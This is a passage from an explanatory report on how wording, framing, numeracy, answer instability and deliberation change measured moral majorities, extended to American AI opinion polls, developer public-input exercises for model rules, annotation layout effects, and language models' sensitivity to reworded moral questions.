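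People may also want to share benefits fairly, and "your grandchildren's generation" calls to mind people they love, while "100 years from now" does not. Graham and colleagues worried that people were choosing the equal policy just because it looked fair, so they replaced it in the second version. But its replacement was also the middle option, between a policy that gave most to the respondent's generation and one that gave it nothing, and people who dislike extremes might have chosen it for that reason. Its 51% support came from a sample of about 1,900 people, too few to establish that a majority favored it.

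When the question used disastrous floods instead of deaths, about 40% chose the last option in each version, and no policy had a majority. But in all four versions, most people chose a policy other than the one that did most for their own generation. This finding is more robust than support for any particular division.

The direction of a matching task can affect answers as much as its subject does. Frederick and Daniel Read asked people to compare money today with money in 30 years. When people named the amount in 30 years that would be as good as $100 today, the median was $10,000, which makes a future dollar worth a hundredth of a present one. When they named the amount today that would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, which makes a future dollar worth half a present one. If answers about lives behave the same way, a figure such as 45 to one reflects how the question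 was asked as well as what the public thinks.

### Numeracy and framing

Researchers usually measure numeracy with a short test. Isaac Lipkus and colleagues published one with 11 questions in 2001. Respondents estimate, for example, how often a fair die would come up even in 1,000 rolls, and convert a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a car into the percentage of tickets that win. The Berlin Numeracy Test has four harder questions, which better distinguish levels of skill among educated people. Some researchers instead ask people to rate their own skill, which is quicker, but the ratings also reflect confidence.

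In 2006 Ellen Peters and colleagues used the 11-question test to study framing. People rated the work of students whose exam results were given as, for example, either 74% correct or 26% incorrect. The frame changed the ratings of less numerate people more than those of more numerate people. In another experiment, people could win money by drawing a coloured jellybean from a bowl. One bowl had 9 coloured beans among 100, and the other offered a better chance, with 1 among 10. A third of the less numerate people chose the bowl with 9, compared with 5% of the more numerate.

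Skill with numbers did not always help. Peters and colleagues asked some people to rate a bet that gave them a 7/36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise paid nothing. Others rated a slightly worse version, in which they would lose five cents if they didn't win. More numerate people rated the worse bet as more attractive, probably because comparing $9 with five cents made $9 look large. Less numerate people showed no such difference.

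In 2008, Peters and Irwin Levin used five variants of the disease problem, which is closer to a moral question than exam marks or jellybeans are. They asked participants whether they preferred the certain or the risky programme, and also to rate each programme separately. Among more numerate people, the separate ratings almost completely accounted for the choices. Among less numerate people, the frame had a large effect that the ratings did not explain. This suggests that the two groups reached their answers differently. The frame may still have affected more numerate people, since it could have influenced how attractive they found each programme.

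There is therefore little evidence on how numeracy affects moral majorities. These experiments show that numeracy can change the size of a framing effect, but they do not show a moral majority reversing only among less numerate people. There is also reason to doubt that numeracy would prevent a reversal, since the majority opinion among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's academics reversed even though they were probably more numerate than the public.

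### A majority in a mixed sample

Numeracy could still decide a close result. If a share *q* of the sample understands the numbers, and support is *a* among those who do and *b* among those who don't, total support is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. If support is 60% among those who understand the numbers and 40% among those who don't, a majority is in favour only if more than half the sample understands them. Two pollsters could ask the same question and report opposite majorities because one recruited a more numerate sample.

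The refugee experiment shows how common misunderstanding can be, even among university students. Although the instructions gave the number of patients each plane could keep alive, only 60% of the students recognised that a plane would save about the same number in either camp. Another 23% thought it would save substantially more in the large camp, and 17% thought it would save substantially more in the small one.

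The British survey did not test numeracy, but Graham and colleagues report its results by education. When the options included an equal division of lives, 57% of people with degrees chose it, as did 56% of those with other qualifications but only 42% of those with none. People without qualifications were also more likely to state no preference, but even among those of them who chose a policy, only about 49% chose the equal division. The overall majority of 54% therefore depended partly on how many people without qualifications took part. However, education is a poor substitute for numeracy, and people without qualifications may also differ in age and circumstances.

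A pollster can add a question that checks understanding and report the majority separately for people who pass, but must then decide which mistakes disqualify an answer. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded students who thought the plane would save more lives in the small camp, because that belief would justify preferring the small camp. They kept students who thought it would save more lives in the large camp, because that mistake should have weakened the effect. This was reasonable for testing a theory about numbing, but a poll that did the same would count some people who misunderstood the question and exclude others.

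## Asking the same people again, after reflection or debate

In most of the experiments described so far, each person saw one frame and researchers compared groups. A gap between groups shows that the frame affected some people, but the same gap can arise whether half the population would change their answer or nearly all of it would. To find out which, researchers have to question the same people more than once.

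### What two percentages allow

Suppose that random groups from one population answer under two frames, and that a share *p* choose an option under the first and a share *q* under the second. Let *a* be the share of people who would choose the option only under the first frame, *b* the share who would choose it only under the second, and *c* the share who would choose it under both. Then *p* = *a* + *c* and *q* = *b* + *c*, so the share who would change their answer is

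*a* + *b* = *p* + *q* − 2*c*.

This share is smallest, equal to the gap |*p* − *q*|, when everyone who changes moves in the same direction. It is largest when as few people as possible choose the option under both frames. If *p* + *q* is 1 or less, *c* can be zero, and as many as *p* + *q* can change. If the sum is more than 1, at least *p* + *q* − 1 must choose the option both times, so at most 2 − *p* − *q* can change.

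In the disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme under one wording and 22% under the other, so between 50% and 94% of such students would have changed their answer if asked both versions. At the upper end, 72% would switch in the usual direction, 22% would switch in the opposite direction, and 6% would give the same answer twice. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Case | Shares under the two frames | Would change their answer |
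|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 72% and 22% | 50% to 94% |
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | 64% and 23% | 41% to 87% |
| Speeches against democracy, 1941 | 62% and 46% | 16% to 92% |
| American assisted dying, 2013 | 70% and 51% | 19% to 79% |
| Not pushing the man in Footbridge, by order | 76% and 80% | 4% to 44% |

Sampling error widens these ranges further. Individual opinions may also change with the wording even when the totals match. If half the public supports a rule under each wording, the share of people who switch sides could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

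The lower limit gives the minimum share of a majority that depends on its frame. At least 50 of the 72 percentage points of support for the certain programme, or 69% of that majority, came from students who would have rejected it in the other frame. For assisted dying in 2013, at least 19 of the 70 points, or 27%, depended on the "painless means" question.

### The dispute over 80%

Demaree-Cotton tried to estimate from group comparisons how often a frame determines a moral judgement. In one example, an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about its model year because cars from that year have a known defect. People judged the lie both when the buyer was a stranger and when she was a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton subtracted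 the second figure from the first and concluded that 22% of people would have given a different judgement in the other order and 78% would not.

Averaged over 30 statistically significant results, the same subtraction put the share of judgements unchanged by framing at 80%. This bears on the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that framing makes moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without a supporting argument. Demaree-Cotton thought 80% was probably reliable enough for some initial trust.

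McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reject the inference, arguing that a difference between two groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgement depends on the frame, and that the subtraction hides differences between people. By the formula above, subtraction gives the right answer only if nobody moves against the general trend, which Demaree-Cotton assumes. Without that assumption, the 30 results allow an average as low as about 31% and no higher than 80%.

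The true figure is probably closer to 80% than to 31%, because a frame that makes an option look better to most people is unlikely to make it look worse to nearly as many others. But some people will shift in the opposite direction, if only because they answer inconsistently, so 80% is too high for these judgements.

It could still be too low for moral judgements in general. Demaree-Cotton points out that most of the 30 results concern strange dilemmas on which people have no strong opinion, and that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. But a question outside the laboratory may contain several frames. If each of three frames independently determined 20% of judgements, then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, would depend on at least one of them. Demaree-Cotton mentions this worry and says nobody had yet tested how frames combine.

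A similar argument followed a 2018 book in which the philosopher Joshua May held that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) criticise May's estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if those estimates were right. The second point is correct for a polled majority, because a frame that moves only 20% of people, all in the same direction, can overturn any majority below 70%. Demaree-Cotton, in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, has since questioned the assumption that if an irrelevant factor would change a belief, the belief must have been formed in a defective way.

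### Showing both frames to the same people

The obvious remedy is to count the people who switch, but few researchers have done so. Only 19 of the 109 articles in McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis included results from within-subjects experiments. The average effect in those was *d* = 0.67, against 0.50 between subjects, but the two numbers are not comparable. The first is the average change divided by how much people's changes vary, and the second is the gap between groups divided by how much people's answers vary.

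Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects experiments alone cannot accurately estimate how far framing affects moral judgement. They tested four types of moral framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. This conclusion does not extend to all moral judgements, since how easily a person is swayed can vary greatly between questions.

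Counting people who switch answers can misstate the effect of framing, because the first question can influence the second answer, as it did among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's academics. A long gap between the two questions makes that less likely, but it gives people more time to change their answers for reasons unrelated to the frame. Researchers therefore need to know how often people change their answers when the question stays the same.

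### The same question a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning neither. They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, in the same order. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make the stories harder to recognise.

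On average, 14% of people moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The share ranged from 8% in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% in the case of someone who could redirect poisonous gas from five workers to one. The average reversal was 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Although 54% of participants reversed at least one judgement, most of those reversed only one or two, so the changes did not come from a few careless people.

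To test whether the participants had changed their minds by thinking about the dilemmas, the researchers questioned 241 of them a third time after another week. A considered change of mind ought to last, but people who had reversed a judgement between the first two sessions were much more likely to reverse it again than those who had not were to reverse theirs for the first time. Many had presumably given an unusual answer one week and gone back to their usual one the next. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for 19% of the reversals. The researchers acknowledge that self-reports are a weak test, because people often don't know why they changed an answer.

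If 14% of respondents change their answers when the frame stays the same, and 20% change them in a within-subjects experiment that switches frames, we cannot attribute the full 20% to the frame. The experiment needs a comparison group that answers twice under the same frame.

### Random change and change in one direction

How much this instability matters to a majority depends on its direction. Suppose that everyone has a steady view but that each answer departs from it with probability *e*, whichever side the person is on. If a share *t* really favour a rule, the share *m* who say so is *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*, and therefore

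*m* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*t* − ½).

Random changes in people's answers move the measured majority closer to 50% but don't reverse it, as long as people express their real view more often than not. The retest gives the size of this effect. If each answer has probability *e* of differing from the person's real view, two answers from the same person differ with probability *r* = 2*e*(1 − *e*). Random change then multiplies the majority's margin above 50% by 1 − 2*e*, which equals √(1 − 2*r*). With *r* at 14%, this factor is 0.85, so a real majority of 60% would appear as 58.5%. With *r* at 20%, as in the gas dilemma, it would appear as 57.7%.

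If the same 14% of people had all left the majority, it would have fallen from 60% to 46%. Frames tend to produce this kind of one-way change, and a change of task can too. Random error cannot explain the gap between choice (54%) and matching (86%) among Landy and colleagues' students, since it would have affected both tasks.

Instability can also reverse a majority if it is more common on one side. Suppose 55% of people favour a rule but are unsure, and on any given day a fifth of them answer "no". The other 45% oppose the rule and never waver. Only 44% would then say yes, so every poll would show a majority against the rule, even though nobody's underlying view has changed and each wavering answer is unpredictable.

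### Kidney patients

Two studies tested how stable people's answers are when they consider a choice that hospitals face. Developers of AI systems that make moral decisions often learn people's preferences from a single survey, and the researchers wanted to know whether one was enough. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant, and their weight.

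The study had ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their characteristics shuffled. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

Where more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, individuals hardly ever changed their choice. In controversial cases, 10% to 18% of answers changed on average. Answers on the most evenly divided pair split 53% to 47%, and people departed from their most common choice 14% of the time. That 14% is similar to the figure for the sacrificial dilemmas, but the two measure different things. Two answers picked at random from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their choice in any of the six cases.

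Carelessness does not seem to explain this. People took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. For the most evenly divided pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People were also more likely to change their answer when a statistical model of their other choices gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Answers were therefore least stable where the majority was narrowest and easiest to overturn. However, Boerstler and colleagues did not examine whether the majority changed from session to session. Some of the instability may have been an order effect, though random shuffling would have stopped it from consistently favouring one patient.

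Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and found that 6% to 20% of answers changed, depending on the case. To find out whether these were noise or real changes of mind, they used each person's choices in a session to model how much weight that person gave to each characteristic, then compared the models over time.

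For about half of the participants, the models grew simpler as the sessions went on, putting more weight on the characteristic that mattered most to each person. These participants may have worked out what they cared about, or they may equally have been tired and stopped reading the other characteristics. The largest of the other groups, 153 people, changed both their answers and the weights behind them, which could mean they had no settled view or were considering each pair afresh.

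Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were more than random noise because they were more frequent in cases people found difficult. But noise would also cause more changes in those cases, because when two patients seem almost equally deserving, a tiny fluctuation in mood or attention is enough to change the choice. A better sign of real change is that models from sessions further apart agreed less, since pure noise should not increase with time. However, the correlation was only −0.12, and growing fatigue could also have produced it.

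The researchers concede that choices alone cannot show whether the changes are noise or people learning what they think, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. If the changes are noise, averaging several sessions gives a better estimate than any single session, but if people are learning, their later answers should count for more.

### Time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection makes answers depend less on the frame. They asked half of the academics in their study to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they would respond if the case were described differently. These participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds after each case before answering. The instructions raised the median time spent on the first trolley case from 49 to 98 seconds, and on the first problem about lives saved or deaths from 45 to 77 seconds.

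The effects of framing and order did not shrink. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small reduction in the order effects on the trolley cases.

Reflection did change the answers in another way. Among people without the special instructions, 54% gave the same rating to diverting the trolley and to the harsher act they saw. Among those told to reflect, 39% did, so most people no longer rated the two acts the same. The order of the cases mattered as much as before. People who reflected may have noticed a real moral difference. But the instructions mentioned "different moral dimensions" and "variants of the scenario", which could have acted as another frame by suggesting that the cases ought to differ.

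Fifteen seconds is a short minimum for reflection, and philosophers' years of study are also a form of reflection. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later experiment that tested five kinds of frame on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing significantly affected the philosophers only in a version of the disease problem. Laypeople were significantly affected there and also by a simple choice between "saving" and "killing". Expertise may therefore protect people against some frames, but a significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ. By a looser statistical standard, three of the five frames affected the philosophers and four affected the laypeople.

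### Opposing frames and discussion

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's academics had to imagine the other description themselves, but in an experiment published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman showed it to some participants. One group read a problem like the disease problem in a single frame. A second group read it in one frame and then in the opposite one. A third group discussed it in small groups before answering, either only with people who had read the same frame or with some who had read the other.

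The frame had its usual large effect on people who saw only one description. The effect largely disappeared among those who also saw the opposite description, and among those in groups whose members had read different descriptions. Discussion among people who had all read the same frame reduced the effect less reliably, as one would expect when nobody has a different view of the problem to contribute. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found the same contrast for emphasis framing in an earlier experiment. Participants read an article on campaign finance that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The article's effect persisted after conversations among people who had read the same article, but not after conversations among people who had read different ones.

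These results can be reconciled with those of Schwitzgebel and Cushman, whose participants also saw both kinds of description. Druckman's participants could see that "saved" and "die" described the same choice, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's two problems were about different disasters, so their participants had no indication of this.

Showing people opposing frames therefore comes closest to removing the frame's influence, at least where the two descriptions are logically equivalent. Someone who has read both that 200 people will live and that 400 will die has all the facts in either wording. With emphasis framing, the organisers still have to decide which considerations to include. An article on free speech and another on special interests balance each other, but a third about the cost to taxpayers might move opinion again. The order of the two descriptions can also matter, so a careful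 pollster would vary it.

After debate, total support can be nearly the same under both frames even if many individuals' answers still depend on the initial frame. If support under the two frames went from 72% and 22% to 48% and 45%, for example, the earlier formula shows that the frame could still affect anywhere from 3% to 93% of individuals. Discussion also makes the margin of error larger than the usual formula gives. Members of a group influence one another, so 100 people in groups of four provide less information than 100 people who answered alone.

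### Behind a veil of ignorance

Some methods aim to make people more impartial rather than less sensitive to wording. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they would occupy. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman turned the idea into an exercise and tested it on more than 6,000 people in seven experiments, published in 2019. Participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a dilemma, then answered the ordinary version of the question.

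In Footbridge, for example, a person behind the veil has a five in six chance of being one of the people on the track and a one in six chance of being the man on the bridge, so anyone who wants to survive should hope that someone pushes the man. People who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, to favour self-driving cars that minimise deaths, and to give real money to the more effective of two charities. Huang and colleagues ran further comparisons to rule out the possibility that people were just repeating their first answer or responding to the numbers.

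The exercise moves answers in one direction, so it can reverse a majority just as a frame can. Whether that is an improvement depends on a moral argument. Those who think morality requires giving equal weight to everyone's interests can say the veil removes a bias. But someone who believes the man on the bridge has a right not to be used as a means will reply that the exercise ignores this right, because participants consider only which gamble a self-interested person would take.

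The equal-chance version of the veil is closer to the economist John Harsanyi's than to Rawls's. Rawls did not let people behind the veil assume equal probabilities, and he thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. An exercise built on his version might move opinion in a different direction. The experiments compared people who had done the exercise with people who had not, so they do not establish whether it makes answers less dependent on wording. A researcher could test this by giving the exercise to half of the participants in the disease problem and measuring the gap between answers to the "saved" and "die" wordings in each half.

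### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, combines several of these methods. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and send them a briefing with arguments from competing sides. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts and politicians, and repeat the questionnaire they answered at the start.

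Druckman found that framing effects faded in mixed groups and when people heard opposing arguments, so there is reason to expect answers given after such discussions to depend less on wording. But the usual before-and-after comparison cannot confirm this. If everyone answers the same questions in the same words both times, a rise in support from 45% to 60% shows that opinion changed, but not what a different wording would have found on either occasion. The briefing is also a frame, because someone chose which arguments to print and how much space to give them. A panel of advisers from different sides can make those choices fairer, but the briefing still frames the issue.

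Organisers of a deliberative poll could measure how much its result depends on wording by adding a split ballot. They would randomly divide the participants into two halves and ask each half a different wording of the question, both before and after the event. If a 20-point gap between the halves shrank to 5 points, deliberation would have removed most of the wording's effect on the total. If both halves moved 15 points in the same direction and the gap stayed at 20, deliberation would have changed people's opinions but left the majority as dependent on the wording as before. To test the briefing as well, the organisers would need at least two versions, each given to a random part of the sample and discussed in separate groups.

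## Surveys about AI and public-input exercises by AI developers

In 2026, American pollsters asked about AI in many different wordings. Comparing their results shows which majorities recur, but it is a weaker test of wording effects than a split ballot because the polls also differed in date, sample and method.

### Concern, harm and the middle answer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the margin depended heavily on the question.

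Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. They could answer "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Pew reversed the order of the first two answers for some people and always put the third last. Quinnipiac University, whose poll is also among Roser's five, asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm.

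Roser left out polls of online panels that anyone can join. One such poll is in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for which the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports a rare result in the other direction, on whether AI will be more helpful or more harmful in the future.

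| Poll | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 52% | 9% | 37% "equally" |
| Quinnipiac University, from Roser | 55% | 34% | None reported |
| AI Policy Institute | 56% | 18% | 19% neutral |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 39% | 42% | None reported |

Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's, so Pew's middle answer may have attracted mostly people who would otherwise have been positive. The two questions also measure different things, because a person can feel more worried than excited and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

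The wording of the middle answer may matter too. People with both strong hopes and strong fears can choose Pew's "equally concerned and excited", but they are unlikely to call themselves neutral. This could explain why the AI Policy Institute's "neutral" option drew only about half as many people as Pew's middle answer.

Pew also changed its wording over time. In 2021 it put a short definition before the question and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". By December 2022 it had dropped both, and the share of respondents more concerned than excited had barely changed, from 37% to 38%. By the following summer that share was 52%, with no further change of wording. The large rise therefore reflects a change in opinion, or in who answered, rather than a change in the question.

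A question can also prompt a worry that people would not have raised themselves. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is plausible, but the question presents the threat as possible and asks only how much it worries people. Fewer people might say the threat is real if asked directly.

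### Too fast, slower or stopped

Polls on the pace of AI agree more closely. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in AP-NORC's September survey said AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the other answers as 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February survey that also offered "not sure", in which 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure.

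The share worried about the pace was nearly the same in both surveys, but the combined share who said it was right or too slow was 14 points lower in Pew's. "Not sure" may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen one of those two answers, although opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the surveys.

Questions about jobs show a similar pattern. When CBS News (2026) asked in May whether AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of American jobs, 65% said decrease and 18% said increase. In June, Pew asked about the next 20 years and included "not sure" as an answer option; 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more.

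In other polls, between about 60% and 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. The lowest figure comes from a Fox News poll about the "use" of AI, described in *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026). The highest comes from an early May poll that YouGov (2026) compares with its own similar question from a few weeks later. In a March Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that development needs to slow down, according to the campaign group Public Citizen (2026).

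CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both policies, so a poll that makes people choose between slowing and pausing may hide how many would support both.

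### Control, bans and standards

About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC survey called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The AI Policy Institute found similar levels of support when it asked people to agree or disagree with three statements, with 86% agreeing that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Neither format required people to trade one goal off against another. AP-NORC's respondents rated each priority separately, and about half also rated promoting innovation as highly important.

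In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 people in seven countries to weigh safety against innovation. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, choosing one from each pair and rating both on a seven-point scale. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

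People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The differences for the other two features were about a quarter as large. The ratings showed the same preferences, but even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint. Someone who saw only the choices could therefore think that people reject innovation-oriented regulation, when they only like it less. Like the Moral Machine's weights, the 12-point difference does not show how many people put safety first.

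The available alternatives made the most difference in the AI Policy Institute's questions about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

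Supporters of a ban could cite the first row as proof that most voters agree with them, and opponents could cite the second. A voter who thinks standards are best and no regulation is worst would choose the ban in the first row but not in the second, so the same opinion can produce both results, as with equal treatment in the surveys on self-driving cars. If similar people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters would have answered in this way.

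Standards won both pairings, but they might not have had a majority if voters had chosen among all three options. The percentages imply only that at least 44% preferred standards to both alternatives (66 + 78 − 100). The true share is probably well above that, because the people who reject a ban and those who reject an unregulated industry overlap.

The wording may have raised support for the standards, because that option mentioned preventing the use of AI to create bioweapons or evade human control. People were therefore choosing a purpose as well as a type of rule. In its data centre questions, the group described a local ban in the same words in both pairings. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards, including retraining for workers.

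Support for federal oversight varied less, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Five were choices between two approaches, and three were about a single proposal. Majority support for some form of oversight therefore seems much less dependent on question wording than majority support for a ban.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

Critics of the AI industry often object to describing software as thinking or deciding, because this may mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes opinions. They analysed the answers of 815 Americans surveyed before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

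The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems. For each subject, the researchers edited the same text into two versions, one describing AI in human-like terms and the other in neutral terms. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to the "mechanisms behind them". The survey covered 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control and whether AI is good for society.

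Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A small effect is still possible, as is a larger one from years of exposure, but the result gives little reason to think a pollster could overturn a majority just by describing AI in more human terms.

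Another 97 of the 815 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is convincing, but the second is less so because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change. The articles also gave people new claims to consider, so this is closer to emphasis framing than to a change of vocabulary.

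### Anthropic's public constitution

When an AI developer asks the public for input, a majority opinion can become an instruction to a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles against which a model compares possible responses. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes the process.

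The organisers wrote about twenty statements to start the vote. Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows one short statement at a time, and answered "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They also submitted 1,127 statements of their own for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 per person, so each participant judged only a small part of the list. The organisers' statements served as examples of what a rule should look like, and may have influenced what people proposed.

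A simple majority was not enough for a statement to succeed. Polis sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns, which in this case produced two groups. It then scores each statement by roughly the product of the groups' levels of agreement:

score ≈ *p*₁ × *p*₂.

A statement with 90% agreement in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 90% in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.45. The organisers kept statements with high scores. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it can also magnify the effect of wording. If a less attractive wording lowered agreement with the first statement by ten points in each group, its score would fall from 0.81 to 0.64, and it could miss the cutoff despite having 80% support.

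The organisers then removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote them for training. A statement about what the AI "should" do became an instruction to choose the response that best fits a description. The people who voted for the original statements did not vote on the final wording.

This rewriting can change what a rule requires. Someone who agrees that an AI should not give dangerous advice may want it to refuse whenever there is a risk. But an instruction to choose the less dangerous of two responses still requires choosing one when both are dangerous. Merging statements causes a similar problem, because the combined principle may cover cases that supporters of one original statement never considered.

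### OpenAI's ranked answers

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge examples instead of rules. Participants read requests on contested subjects, ranked four possible AI responses to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and looked for disagreements with the participants' rankings.

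Example responses are less vague than a rule such as "be impartial", since participants can see what the model would say. But participants could rank only the responses they were shown. As in the experiments with decoys, a different fourth response might have changed which of the others came first. A response can also rank first because of its tone or length, in which case its rank is weak evidence of what participants think of the principle it was meant to illustrate.

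OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its staff adopted some and postponed or rejected others without applying a fixed voting threshold. So the organisers, not the participants, worded each proposal, as was the case with Anthropic's final principles.

Neither exercise randomly assigned people to different wordings of the same rule or request. The high agreement both organisations reported may well be real, particularly on broad principles, but their data cannot be used to distinguish support for a principle from support for a particular wording of it.

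### From ratings to training labels

Developers also collect judgements more routinely, by paying people to label examples that models learn from. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Christoph Kern, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues tested whether the layout of the task matters. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The versions differed in whether the two questions shared a screen and in their order.

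The share of tweets labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between the screen designs. The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each design, and the models' predictions differed too.

The response format can have a similar effect on judgements of AI responses. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover, in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), compared scores for individual responses with choices between pairs. The two formats implied different preferences in about 60% of cases. Outright reversals were less common than that, because two responses can receive the same score even when a person slightly prefers one. Still, which model looked better depended partly on whether evaluators used scores or choices.

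### When the model answers a reworded question

People who choose a rule for an AI model also need to check whether the model follows it when users phrase their questions differently. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Nino Scherrer, Claudia Shi and colleagues gave 28 language models 1,367 moral scenarios and asked about each in several forms. Most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. But some models' answers changed with the form of the question, even in these cases.

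In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of several leading models of the time. Most of the models, unlike the human participants, tended to answer "no" whichever course of action "no" stood for, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

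Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may be less sensitive to wording, so the results are better evidence of what developers need to test than of how often current models fail. A tendency to say "no" moves every answer in the same direction, whereas many of the changes in people's choices between kidney patients may have cancelled out.

Suppose most people agree that an employee should report a colleague's dangerous mistake, and a developer trains a model to give that advice. If the model tends to answer "no" to such questions, it may pass a test that asks "Should I keep quiet?" but give the opposite advice to a user who asks "Should I report it?"

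## Whether a majority that changes with the wording is evidence of what is right

The correctness claim rests on the idea that many people together are less likely to be wrong than any one of them. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet proved a version of this idea, which philosophers now call his jury theorem. It applies when a group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. The competence condition requires that each person has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. The independence condition requires that one person's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is right. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

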